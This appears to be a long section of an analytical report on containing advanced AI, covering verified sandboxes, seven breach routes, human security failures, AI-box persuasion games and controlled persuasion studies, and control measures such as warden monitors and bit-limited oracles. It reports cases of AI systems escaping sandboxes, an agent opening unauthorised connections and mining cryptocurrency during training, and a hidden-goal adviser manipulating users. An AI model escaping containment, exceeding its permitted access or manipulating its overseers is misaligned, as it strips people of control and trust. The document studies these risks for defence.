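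Another response is to build the AI from parts with proven properties. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that nobody can test arbitrary systems for alignment (whether a system does what its designers intend). They propose combining proven parts only in ways that preserve those properties. If a model always finishes within a fixed number of steps, a filter can also test each output and replace a bad one with something harmless. Running the model in a loop, as an agent does, removes the guarantee that it will finish, unless the loop has a limit too. The hard part is defining an unacceptable output precisely enough for the filter to recognise it.

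### Proving things about the enclosure

Formal verification means writing down exactly what a program should do and then proving mathematically that it does it. A small program called a proof checker verifies each step. Unlike a test on sample inputs, the proof covers every input and every sequence of events that the mathematical model allows.

Proving that the enclosure holds avoids the halting problem. The enclosure is a particular program that people wrote, and the proof can apply to any program inside it without predicting what that program will do. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small operating system, down to the bytes that the processor runs. Their theorem shows that no program a user starts in xv6's sandbox can corrupt the system's core or change any file, except through access it was given at the start.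 The program can still print anything on the console, so the theorem would not protect the person reading the output.

The established example is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the smallest core of an operating system, and it controls which memory each program can use and which programs can communicate with each other. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes machine-checked proofs that seL4's code meets its specification and that it enforces confidentiality and integrity, which broadly mean that programs cannot read or change what they have no right to. *PROMISE* (2026), which uses seL4 to test AI provers, also lists proofs about the compiled program. A sandbox built on such a kernel would have a much stronger innermost barrier than the commercial products that Babcock and colleagues surveyed.

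The proof applies to real equipment only if several assumptions hold. One is that the chip behaves like its model. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the RISC-V industry body's own formal description of its processors and found a bug in the description. The proof also doesn't cover faulty chips or stray radio signals if the model omits them, or Lampson's covert channel through the machine's speed if the model has no clock. The proof checker must also be correct, though it is small enough for people to examine closely.

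The specification must also capture what people wanted. Kaashoek and Zeldovich claim only the exact statement they proved, not that xv6 is free of bugs. That statement does not cover one process leaking data to another, which is what Lampson worried about. Specifications are hard to write, and AI does not yet write them reliably. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translations from plain language into formal requirements usually have the right form but often the wrong meaning, so a proof based on them could give false assurance.

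Proofs about software don't cover what the staff do. An employee can connect a cable that the specification assumed was absent, or carry a disk out of the facility, without making any theorem about the kernel false.

In *Mythos and the Unverified Cage*, Blain (2026) proposes a more limited check for AI sandboxes, in response to an April 2026 test in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos got out of a sandbox after testers told it to try. Blain's company makes a tool that searches code for certain classes of arithmetic error. For each suspicious calculation, the tool either finds values that cause the error or proves that none exist within stated bounds. Blain reports finding errors in four real projects, including two NASA flight-software frameworks and a cryptographic library. The library's developers fixed theirs.

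None of the four was an AI sandbox, and Blain did not measure how often the tool raises false alarms. Blain suggests that it could have caught the flaw behind the Mythos escape, but this assumes the flaw was arithmetic, which Anthropic had not said and Blain treats as unverified. A clean result would rule out only the classes of error the tool looks for. The proposal is a good reason to examine sandbox code before relying on it to contain a capable model, but it offers much weaker assurance than a proof like seL4's.

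### Cheaper proofs

Until recently, formal verification took too much work to be practical for most software. Jane Street, a trading firm that long considered full formal methods not worthwhile, says that verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of code took 25 person-years and about 23 lines of proof per line of code.

AI has sharply reduced the work this takes. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified the 6,657 lines of xv6 in 102 days, including the time to build their framework, with AI agents helping to write about 1.6 million lines of proof. The comparison with seL4 is rough. seL4's proofs cover confidentiality and theirs do not, but xv6 is harder to verify in one respect because it runs on several processors at once. People also did much of the thinking, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper on the project. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026)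 estimates that using AI to redo all of seL4's proofs would cost between $0.9 million and $1.8 million in fees, based on one system's average price per problem.

Others have verified much more than kernels. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs came to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). The Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that they rule out memory errors for inputs of up to 64 megabytes, and that the work uncovered hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed. Hickey's *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes one researcher directing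 AI agents for five weeks to produce a verified chain from application code to a chip design. None of these projects verified a facility that holds a large AI model, but the cost of proofs is no longer a good reason to leave a sandbox unverified.

Operators could accept proofs even from an AI that they suspect of wanting to escape, because the proof checker rejects bad proofs from any source. But they could not safely let that AI write the specification, because a valid proof of the wrong statement would still pass.

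The part of a formally verified system that people have to get right can be fairly small. In *AlphaProof Code* (2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google proved security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal with about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proofs assume that about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description are correct. A team could read that much, though it could still miss something. In Philipp's *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an AI agent wrote 77,700 lines of security software, and a prover confirmed 49,280 claims about it. Supervising the agent cost 20 to 40 times less than verifying the code by hand, but several critical defects still got past the proofs. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about these methods but warns that people mean many different things by "formally verified", so judging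 that claim about an AI enclosure requires seeing the theorem that was proved.

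## By what routes could a breach happen?

Even if a sandbox is proven secure, a breach could come through the technician who repairs the cooling, the customer who runs the system's code, or the owner who decides to connect it to the internet. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala (2016) classifies the ways an AI could become free to act and argues that any one of them would be enough. It might escape, its owners might release it, or it might stay inside and end up in control because people do whatever it advises. Sotala was replying to some critics who treat the danger from AI as a chain of events that must all happen: the system gets out, then gains power, then avoids notice.

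If seven independent routes each had a 5% chance of leading to a breach, the chance of at least one breach would be 1 − 0.95^7, or about 30%. Closing one route completely would lower it only to about 26%. These numbers are invented. A long list of routes can also mislead, because splitting one threat into three makes the list look more alarming without making a breach more likely.

Leaving aside persuasion of the staff, the published threats fall into seven classes, and each needs a different assumption to fail.

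| Route | Assumption that has to fail |
|---|---|
| Flaws in the software or hardware | The barriers work as their designers believe |
| Maintenance, updates and supplies | Whatever comes in from outside is safe |
| Leakage across an air gap | A computer with no network connection cannot send anything |
| Outsiders who steal the weights or free the system | Nobody who can reach the system wants it out |
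| Designs, code and advice that people use | People can tell what the output will do |
| A breach during training | The system is harmless until someone has tested it |
| Opening by the owners | The owners want the perimeter to stay shut |

### Flaws, repairs and spare parts

Babcock and colleagues put forward the simplest threat, a flaw in the enclosure's software or hardware. Blain wrote in April 2026 that nobody had formally verified the sandbox code around the most capable models. Models got through ordinary sandboxes several times that year, so the threat is real for software of ordinary quality. Luuk's objection still applies to better software, because a superintelligence cannot use a flaw that does not exist. Engineers could probably remove most known kinds of flaw from a sandbox small enough to verify. The hardware would be harder, because they would be buying chips that other companies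 designed and made.

A flaw can also mislead the operators without letting anything out. *AI Sandboxes* (2026), which sets out a threat model for test environments, distinguishes containment breaches, in which harm gets past the boundary, from corruption of the evidence, in which something alters the test equipment or its records and falsely reassures the operators. For example, a compromised model that controls a robot could pass every ordinary test and misbehave only when it encounters a particular object. Its operators might then release it themselves because it passed the tests.

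Even a perfectly built enclosure needs someone to replace worn-out disks and chips with parts made outside it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that the United States relies on Chinese manufacturers for key data-centre components, and that many of these could be compromised. The warning is about spying and sabotage by a foreign state. An AI inside the facility would gain from a compromised part only if it could find and use the weakness, or if whoever planted the weakness wanted to help the AI.

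Better engineering can reduce this dependence but not end it. If a facility only had to run for six months, its operators could stockpile spare parts and refuse every software update. But updates fix known flaws, so the operators would have to choose between leaving those flaws open and letting in new code. In a longer project, they would face this choice repeatedly.

The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) lists the possibility of a system using physical effects to send messages out of its confinement. Shielding and distance can reduce this risk.

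### Thieves and sympathisers

People might steal the model's weights whether or not the AI wants to escape. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, points out that this danger begins as soon as a model exists. If a company stops offering a model to the public and stops using it internally, it ends the risks from those uses, but the weights remain on its disks and are still worth stealing. METR compares powerful models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which researchers must guard long before anyone uses them.

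Theft is probably the least speculative of the seven routes, because it needs only human thieves and something valuable to steal. Companies already plan for it, though not always for the strongest thieves. xAI's safety framework describes its security as sufficient against theft by "a motivated non-state actor", which leaves out governments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the company's containment criteria at 13%. It criticized xAI for not defining "motivated" and for describing its existing security without committing to strengthen it if a model turned out to be more dangerous.

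Thieves who ran the model would have to contain it themselves, presumably with less preparation. Critics of the escape scenarios think defenders can do a lot about theft, though they don't deny that it is possible. In Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a fictional AI called Sable secretly steals its own weights. Kraus (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Sable might struggle to do this if AI companies tightened their security. The same measures would also hinder human thieves.

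Other outsiders might want the system free. *AI Safety Landscape* mentions robot-rights activists, along with wars and terrorist attacks that could break open a facility. Sotala notes that some thinkers have raised the question of moral rights for machines, and not everyone accepts that confining an AI is ethical. Even a designer who knew that the system could not suffer might see it as something like a child. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), Sotala added that someone might release an AI for criminal or terrorist reasons.

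Assessments of the threat from sympathisers rest mostly on guesses about how people would feel towards such a system. Guards and careful hiring could stop most sympathisers, although one who already worked at the facility would be much more dangerous than a crowd at the gate. Engineering is less help against a war, because the guards, the electricity and the law that protects the site all depend on a working state, which no building design can guarantee.

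### Designs, code and advice

Output that the operators have asked for can lead to a breach if people build or run something from it that gives the system a way out they never approved. This can happen only if they don't understand what they are building.

Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think that checking a superintelligence's inventions would fail. They compare it to trying to understand a machine built by an alien race that has a strong incentive to trick its customers. This seems right for some kinds of output and too pessimistic for others. Proof checkers can verify mathematical proofs, and programs that have a readable specification. Clinical trials can test a new medicine even if nobody knows how it works, but they show only what it does to those patients during the trial. The only way to test advice about how to run a company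 or a war may be to follow it and see what happens.

Sotala describes a slower route in which the system does not have to trick anyone. People may lack the time, ability or motivation to check an AI's advice, especially once it has been right for years. Acting on its recommendations becomes normal practice, and challenging them gets harder. As one reason, Sotala cites Bostrom and Yudkowsky's 2011 observation that officials often follow procedures to the letter so that nobody can blame them for mistakes. Following the AI would protect them even better. Robots that detect hostile snipers and point them out to soldiers are another example. If the soldiers have come to trust the robot, they are in a sense carrying out its orders, and giving it a gun would only remove a formality.

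Kraus objects that intelligence is not the same as power. Designing something like a self-copying microscopic factory might be very difficult, particularly for a system only moderately better than people, and billions of people and other AI agents might resist an AI that tried to take over. This is a good reply to stories in which a few clever designs lead quickly to conquest, but a weaker reply to Sotala, because an organisation can lose the habit of overruling its AI adviser without any new technology. But that kind of dependence is visible as it develops. Managers could track how often staff reject the system's advice and treat a fall to zero as a warning sign.

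Engineers can narrow this route by limiting the system to questions whose answers people or simple programs can check, but they cannot close it completely without making the system useless. This restriction would allow a good deal of work in mathematics and software but rule out much of what people hope to get from a superintelligence.

### Before anyone has tested it

A powerful AI could do harm before its release, while its developers were still training it or using it internally. It could sabotage their research, copy its weights to outside computers, or win human supporters. Companies have often treated release as the start of the danger and tested models shortly before it, which would be too late to catch any of this. METR argues that such timing makes sense for cars and toys, where the main risk is to the customer. Babcock and colleagues warned that early tests are also risky, because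 researchers cannot match the containment to abilities they have not yet measured.

A breach during training has already happened on a small scale. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the development of ROME, an AI agent trained partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and the training strengthens whatever earns a reward. During this training, the agent acted outside its intended sandbox. Without being told to, it opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. The developers first learned of this from their security monitoring. A team that watched only the training curves, the graphs that show how well a model is learning, could easily have missed it.

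ROME was nowhere near a superintelligence, and its behaviour does not show that it wanted to leave. The case still shows that a model can do more than learn during training. An agent has to act to learn, so a training sandbox needs to be as secure as a testing sandbox.

The danger a superintelligence would pose during this period depends on how suddenly its abilities appear. If they grow gradually, developers can pause at intervals, test the unfinished model and strengthen the perimeter when they need to. A sudden jump between two tests would leave them with a dangerous system in an enclosure meant for a harmless one. Kraus complains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear why they expect a clean break between systems weak enough to study safely and the first ones strong enough to be a point of no return. Kraus thinks such a jump is far from certain, though that doesn't mean it is unlikely.

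Developers could remove most of this risk by training the system inside the strongest perimeter from the first day. However, they would have to pay for that perimeter before they knew whether they needed it, and accept its delays during the largest computing job they had ever run. Yudkowsky and Soares note that companies currently train their models on computers connected to the internet, most of them belonging to commercial cloud services. METR makes the less demanding recommendation that developers forecast what a model will be able to do, test it before their own staff use it widely, and secure the weights they already have before they train anything more powerful.

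### Owners who open the perimeter

All these defences depend on the owners wanting to keep the system in. Sotala gives several reasons why they might not, starting with money. Businesses have always automated what they could, and a company that let an AI make its decisions might outcompete one that made the AI wait for human approval. Large, established companies may hold back because they have a lot to lose if such a system goes wrong, but a start-up has less to lose and may see autonomy as its chance to overtake them. Losses do not always discourage people. After a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 2012, other firms went on trusting automated trading systems with enormous sums.

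Armies face a similar pressure to act quickly. Sotala cites a study of military robots which found that the US military wanted to move its operators from "in the loop" to "on the loop". An operator in the loop must order each attack, whereas one on the loop supervises the machine and steps in if something goes wrong. In some missile-defence systems, people already had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Sotala acknowledges that these systems follow a preset sequence and are not intelligent. They are evidence only about what happens to human oversight when decisions have to be fast.

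Owners might also release a system because they believe it is safe. They might be right, or they might be relying on the kind of corrupt evidence that *AI Sandboxes* describes. A dying person or a government losing a war might free a dangerous AI out of desperation, because a small chance of rescue looks better than none. Sotala points out that this would be rational for anyone who cared mainly about their own survival. A perimeter that relies on its owners being calm and patient could therefore be weakest in a crisis.

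Voluntary release may be more dangerous than an escape. An escaped AI would have to gather money and computers while its creators hunted for it, and a confined one would have to do so under their supervision. A company that put an AI in charge would give it access to the company's own resources. One careful laboratory cannot prevent such a release, because another group can later build a similar system and release it.

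Yudkowsky and Soares call the idea that laboratories might keep advanced AI in a box "rather quaint", because companies now do everything they can to connect their models to the internet, and customers give them access to email and files. They add that any company that held back would lose control of the future to a more reckless one. The commercial pressure is real, but an agent that reads someone's email has not escaped if its owner can still switch it off, and the companies that sell such agents also run sandboxes. Owners believe today's systems are fairly safe, and they may treat a system that frightens them differently.

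Kraus objects more broadly that the story of Sable rests on unrealistic assumptions. The developers do no real safety testing, hundreds of companies adopt the system just as uncritically, there are no meaningful regulations, and nobody suspects an AI when things go wrong. Kraus expects visible trouble on the way to superintelligence to alarm the public and lead governments to act. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their supplement that humanity is not great at responding to shocks. Kraus says it would take a book to assess that claim.

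The owners can open the facility however secure its building and software are. Preventing that would take a constraint from outside the company, such as a law or the international treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want, which would shut down research that could lead to superintelligence. Under such a treaty, there would be no superintelligence to contain. Less drastic rules would have to apply to every group able to build one, including armies, which are the least likely to let inspectors in.

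### Four breaches by people

Nobody has tried to contain a superintelligence, so the closest comparison is with other places that powerful organisations badly wanted to protect. Four well-known failures to protect such places roughly match some of the routes above.

Van Dine, a researcher at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, recounts that centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, began to break unusually often in late 2009 and 2010. The cause was Stuxnet, a malicious program. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* used inspectors' reports to examine the damage. A loss of 1,000 centrifuges would be more than a tenth of the most the plant ever had installed. The plant's security failed to account for contractors who might help an attacker without knowing it. According to an analysis quoted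 in Schneier's *More on Stuxnet* (2013), security experts had discussed disloyal insiders for years but had overlooked unwitting ones.

The US military made a similar mistake about its classified networks. In 2008, an infected flash drive caused a breach of US military computers. *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures* (Daniel, 2010) reports that William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, described it as the most significant ever. CHDS's *2008 Cyberattack on United States DoD* quotes Lynn as saying "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated". Route Fifty's *The cyberattack that awakened the Pentagon* (2010) describes the program responsible as a "relatively unsophisticated worm".

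Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, already had permission to be inside. The House Intelligence Committee's *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016) estimates that he took 1.5 million classified documents. The agency had assumed that someone it trusted with access would not carry the material away. It then listed security improvements, but the committee found that four were still unfinished in August 2016, more than three years after the first disclosures. The committee harshly criticized Snowden and concluded that he began taking documents months before the event he later called his breaking point. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) disputes the report's accuracy. Much of the official explanation of how he took the documents remains secret.

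The break-in at the Y-12 nuclear site in Tennessee is the best documented of the four. In July 2012, three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, reached and defaced the building that holds most of the US stockpile of highly enriched uranium. POGO, a group that monitors the US government, says in *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* that they sang and chanted for 20 minutes before a guard arrived. Y-12 had planned to spend about $150 million on security that year and had a reputation as one of the most secure places in the country.

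The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes many assumptions that failed at once. The site's managers assumed that guards would investigate alarms, but false alarms were common and guards had grown complacent. Managers also assumed that sending a guard to look could make up for broken equipment, and a camera covering the area had been out of order for about six months. When officers heard hammering on the outside wall, they took the protesters for maintenance workers. Managers received a daily list of faulty equipment, but nobody worked out the combined effect of the faults. Government supervisors relied on the contractors' favorable assessments of themselves. An official review two months before the breach had found a high probability that the site would detect intruders,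 but it had examined only the alarm system.

Although three protesters carried out one of these breaches, the precedents do not show that a superintelligence could get out of any facility. The people behind them had advantages that a contained AI would lack. They could move around, prepare in private and choose their moment, and those behind Stuxnet had a state's resources. Three of the four cases were also attacks from outside, on places designed mainly to keep intruders out. Only Snowden's involved an insider taking something out, and nobody at the agency was treating him as a prisoner. But because the attackers were human, the cases do not establish an upper limit on what a superintelligence could do.

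We can also learn almost nothing from four famous failures about how often a well-guarded place fails. Officials write long reports when protesters reach the uranium, but not about the thousands of nights when nobody does. Lynn said that attackers probed US military networks thousands of times a day and scanned them millions of times, and only some of that activity led to a theft. The record can also be biased in the opposite direction, because victims may hide a breach, as the Pentagon did for two years after the 2008 infection, or never discover it.

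The cases are better evidence about where a perimeter is likely to be weak. All four organisations misjudged what people would do: the contractors who serviced the plant, the staff who moved files between networks, the trusted employee, and the guards who heard the alarm. A facility for a superintelligence would need people in most of these roles, and stronger walls would not make them more reliable.

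## Could it persuade people to let it out?

The best-known evidence that an AI could persuade someone to release it through conversation alone comes from a role-playing game. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky was arguing with people who thought an AI would be safely contained if it could only exchange text with someone determined not to release it. They could not imagine anything it could say that would change their minds. Yudkowsky offered to play the AI while one of them played the gatekeeper, and to pay the gatekeeper if they refused to let it out.

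### The AI-box experiments

Yudkowsky wrote down the rules after the first two games. The players type to each other for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper must keep taking part. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets it out. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words does not count, nor does getting them to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to get free. The person playing the AI may lie freely within the story but may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, and may break character.

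Other rules help the AI. The gatekeeper alone decides whether to release it and cannot consult anyone. The AI player also dictates the result of any test within the story, so a claimed cure for cancer counts as a real cure.

Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March 2002 with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean did in July with $20. Both let the AI out. Yudkowsky later said he then played three more games against people who had offered stakes in the thousands of dollars, and that he won the first, lost the next two and stopped. That makes three releases in five games, but his page of rules lists only the first two games, so the other three results come only from his account.

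Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky defended this rule on a mailing list in July 2002. He argued that people who read a transcript would say they wouldn't have been convinced, while people who don't know what happened have a harder time convincing themselves that it couldn't happen to them. In another message, he said the point was to prove wrong the people who could not imagine being persuaded.

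Provided that the reports are honest, Yudkowsky's games are fairly good evidence that people who are sure they would never let an AI out can be persuaded to, since two such people gave in to a human. But the games are very little evidence of how often a real gatekeeper would give in, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The players were volunteers with an interest in the subject, and even with a random sample, three wins in five would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Nobody outside can check whether an argument won the players over or whether, for example, they thought a release would make people take AI risk more seriously. They also knew that letting the AI out would harm nobody.

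However, some differences from reality favour the gatekeeper. A person played the AI and had only an evening, while a real system might have months and could offer real rewards.

Repetitions by other people have gone worse for the AI. A LessWrong user called Tuxedage played the AI four times and won once. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* describes that win, which came under stricter rules that stopped the gatekeeper from ignoring the AI's messages. (The other win in the title was as gatekeeper.) A third person read the logs and confirmed that both players had kept to the rules. Two gatekeepers then paid $300 each for a game. Tuxedage lost to both, despite having been 90% and 85% confident of winning, according to *AI Box Experiment Update #3*. One gatekeeper had negotiated the right to decide the facts of the story himself. Both gatekeepers said afterwards that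 they had come close to giving in, but Tuxedage advises players that a gatekeeper should win by default.

*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a more recent game, in which Datawitch gave in to a housemate after about four hours, with no money at stake. One commenter offered to play gatekeeper and risk up to $100,000 against $10,000, and predicted that nobody would accept. Others said they had won as gatekeepers, and one of them wondered how many such wins go unreported because everyone expects them. If many do, the AI gets out less often than the published games suggest.

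### What controlled studies have measured

Researchers have since measured how well AI models persuade people, using large samples and comparison groups. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had 19 models argue with British adults about politics. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with professional canvassers and 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could also persuade people to act, by signing a real petition with their name and email address.

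Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared a model against one-sided information cards in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla hid persuasion inside a chatbot that people used for everyday tasks. They give their results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread.

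| Study | People | Task | Effect | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | 76,977 | Discuss a political issue with an AI; the control group had no persuasive conversation | Leading models moved views by 8.6 to 11.8 points out of 100 | 36 to 42% of one model's effect remained after a month |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | 6,923 | Discuss a political issue with an AI or a human persuader | AI moved views 4.6 points further than elite debaters and 5.9 further than canvassers | After 5 to 10 months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and people's from 7.3 to 0.4 |
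| Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues | 14,779 | Sign a petition after discussing it, or a neutral topic, with an AI | Signing rose by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points in two experiments | Measured straight after the conversation |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 10,101 | Make policy, investment or health choices after talking to an AI or reading cards | AI changed more beliefs than the cards on policy and investment; mixed results on health | Measured straight after the conversation |
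| Velez and colleagues | 3,160 | Eight weeks of hidden arguments about a universal basic income, or one open conversation | 0.034 standard deviations for the hidden arguments, 0.36 for the open conversation | In a side experiment on social media, 60% of the effect remained after three weeks |

Current models are already more persuasive in text conversations about policy than the best people researchers have tested. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues made 318 estimates of individual humans' persuasiveness, and none was higher than their estimate for the AI. After 43 of the human debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, its lead shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. These results support the premise that a superintelligence could influence people better than its designers expect. Still, more than half of the people who initially opposed a position did not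 support it after talking to the AI. The other 48% did, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to the various groups of humans.

It is an open question whether a much more capable system would be much more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated from the trend in their results that training with ten times as much computing power made models about 1.6 points more persuasive. Many people expect a superintelligence to win by knowing its gatekeeper intimately, but fitting the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. The trend comes from models available by May 2025, and a superintelligence might persuade in ways it doesn't predict. Still, these measurements give no evidence that a system could talk anyone into anything.

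### From a changed opinion to an open door

A gatekeeper could become more sympathetic to releasing a superintelligence without actually releasing it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues compared 15 versions of their experiment and found almost no correlation (0.05) between how much a version changed people's support for a petition and how many signatures it produced. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already agreed with the cause. So studies of opinion, which make up most of this research, may be a poor guide to what people will do.

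Participants in these experiments also had little to lose. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate some of it to a children's charity. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more than a control group, and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more. Nobody had trained the participants to refuse or threatened them with dismissal if they agreed.

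The closest test to a gatekeeper's job is a small study, *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), in which 120 people made decisions with the help of an AI adviser that sometimes had a hidden goal. In one task, it posed as a coding assistant and tried to get access to the user's whole home folder. Over four tasks, 65.4% of decisions went the way the AI wanted, though some people might have decided the same way without it. Unlike a gatekeeper, the participants had no rule to break and did not know that the adviser was working against them.

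General warnings about persuasion may not help much. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), shoppers chose sponsored products 26.8% of the time when a chatbot only listed them first. They chose them 55.5% of the time when the chatbot actively promoted them, even though the researchers had told the shoppers to expect promotion and had labelled the products. But a shopper has little to lose by taking a recommendation, and would probably be more careful with a dangerous machine.

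Velez and colleagues found that hidden persuasion failed largely because the subject seldom came up. After eight weeks, and despite new features meant to steer people towards economic topics, the chatbot had never mentioned a basic income to 40% of the participants. A facility could use this finding by forbidding its staff to discuss release with the system. Someone would have to enforce the rule for as long as the facility ran, because a single openly persuasive conversation had about ten times the effect of the eight weeks of hidden persuasion.

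The fading of these effects offers limited reassurance, because a gatekeeper has to stay persuaded only long enough to open the door, whereas a voter has to stay persuaded until polling day. Operators could make use of the fading by requiring anyone who approves a release to approve it again a month later, without talking to the system in between. If a gatekeeper's change of mind faded as fast as the changes in political opinion did, more than half of it would be gone by then. The drawback is that every release decision would take at least a month, including urgent ones.

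Averages also matter less to a facility than to a campaign. If any one of twenty people can open the perimeter, the facility's safety depends on whether the most persuadable of them can resist when they are most vulnerable, and none of these studies measured that resistance.

### Sympathy and attachment

A gatekeeper may also release a system without believing anything false. Sotala points out that not everyone accepts the ethics of confining an AI. This applies to staff as well as outsiders, and staff spend far more time with the AI. Tuxedage warned gatekeepers to resist any sympathy for the AI because it would make them lose, even though everyone in the game knew that a person was playing the AI.

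An employee has already broken company rules on behalf of a much weaker system. In June 2022 the Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had been testing the company's chatbot LaMDA for hateful language, had come to believe it was sentient. Lemoine invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and published his conversations with it. Google called his claims wholly unfounded and fired him that July for breaking its data-security policies. He did not try to release LaMDA, and nobody had designed it to persuade him. But his job was to look for its faults, roughly as the staff of a containment facility would.

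Attachment has also led trained guards to help prisoners escape. In April 2022 Vicky White, a senior officer at a jail in Lauderdale County, Alabama, drove away with a prisoner who was awaiting trial for murder. The sheriff said that the two had a relationship, and that the jail's rules required two deputies to escort the prisoner. White was in charge of prisoner transport, and nobody stopped her. One commenter on Datawitch's account pointed out that escapes are rare. But an AI that staff consult all day would get much more of each person's attention than a prisoner gets from any one officer.

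If staff worry that the system is suffering, operators could give them a formal way to raise the question with somebody who has no access to it, so that they do not have to choose between keeping quiet and letting it out. This would probably be safer than trying to hire people who feel no sympathy for machines. If the system really could suffer, those people would be the least likely to notice, and the employees who objected to its confinement might be right.

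### Keeping the listener away from the lock

In the AI-box game, the person who talks to the AI is also the only person who can release it. Real operators can require several people to agree, which Yudkowsky listed as a variant for others to test. If five gatekeepers decided independently and each gave in 60% of the time, as in his five games, all five would give in only about 8% of the time. In practice the figure would lie between 8% and 60%, because an argument that works on one person may work on the next, and colleagues defer to each other. Requiring everyone to agree also blocks more harmless requests. If each of the five independently blocks one harmless request in ten, together they will block about 41% of them.

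Another arrangement takes the power to release the system away from everyone who talks to it. The people who decide never read its words and rely on reports from analysts who do. A persuaded analyst could still argue for release, but without the system's help and to people it had never spoken to. Decisions would be slower and worse informed, since the people making them couldn't ask the system follow-up questions directly. The arrangement protects only the decision about release, so analysts who build what the system designs would be as open to persuasion as before.

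A second AI can also watch the conversation. Wachowiak and colleagues tested a "warden" model that privately warned users when it detected manipulation, and it cut the hidden adviser's success from 65.4% to 30.4%. The warden was a weaker model than the adviser, which is encouraging for overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, but the gap between the two was tiny compared with the gap between any existing model and a superintelligence. The warden also made people more suspicious of honest advisers, whose success fell by 8.6 percentage points. In a hiring task, for example, it too often mistook an ordinary discussion of two candidates for an attempt to steer the choice.

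Limiting how much an AI can write can make it less persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues restricted their AI to messages of about 55 words, sent every 90 seconds, when it had been sending nearly 300 words at once. It had been more persuasive than the coached debaters, but under the limit it was only as persuasive as they were. The people who talked to it also rated their learning about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale, so the limit made the conversations less valuable to them.

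The strictest proposals restrict a system's output far more than a limit to short messages would. *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, analysed the "Oracle AI", a system that only answers questions. Much of the danger from such a system comes from its answers, which operators can limit to a few bits. A bit is the information in a single yes or no, so a system that can send only one bit cannot plead, flatter or make an argument. By comparison, a 300-word reply holds about 1,500 bits and a 55-word reply about 275, based on a classic estimate that written English carries roughly one bit per letter.

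A system limited to yes-or-no answers can still choose which answer to give, and so steer any decision that depends on the answer. A thousand such answers give the operators as much information as a 200-word letter, although the operators choose the questions, so the system cannot choose the subject.

A few bits can be very useful if people already have a list of possibilities and a way to test the one the system picks. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one item out of about a million, so chemists with a million candidate molecules could ask which was the most promising and then test it in the laboratory. But they would have to draw up the list themselves, because the system could not suggest a molecule that nobody had thought of. Nor could it explain why the one it picked should work.

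## What happened when AI systems crossed their boundaries in 2026?

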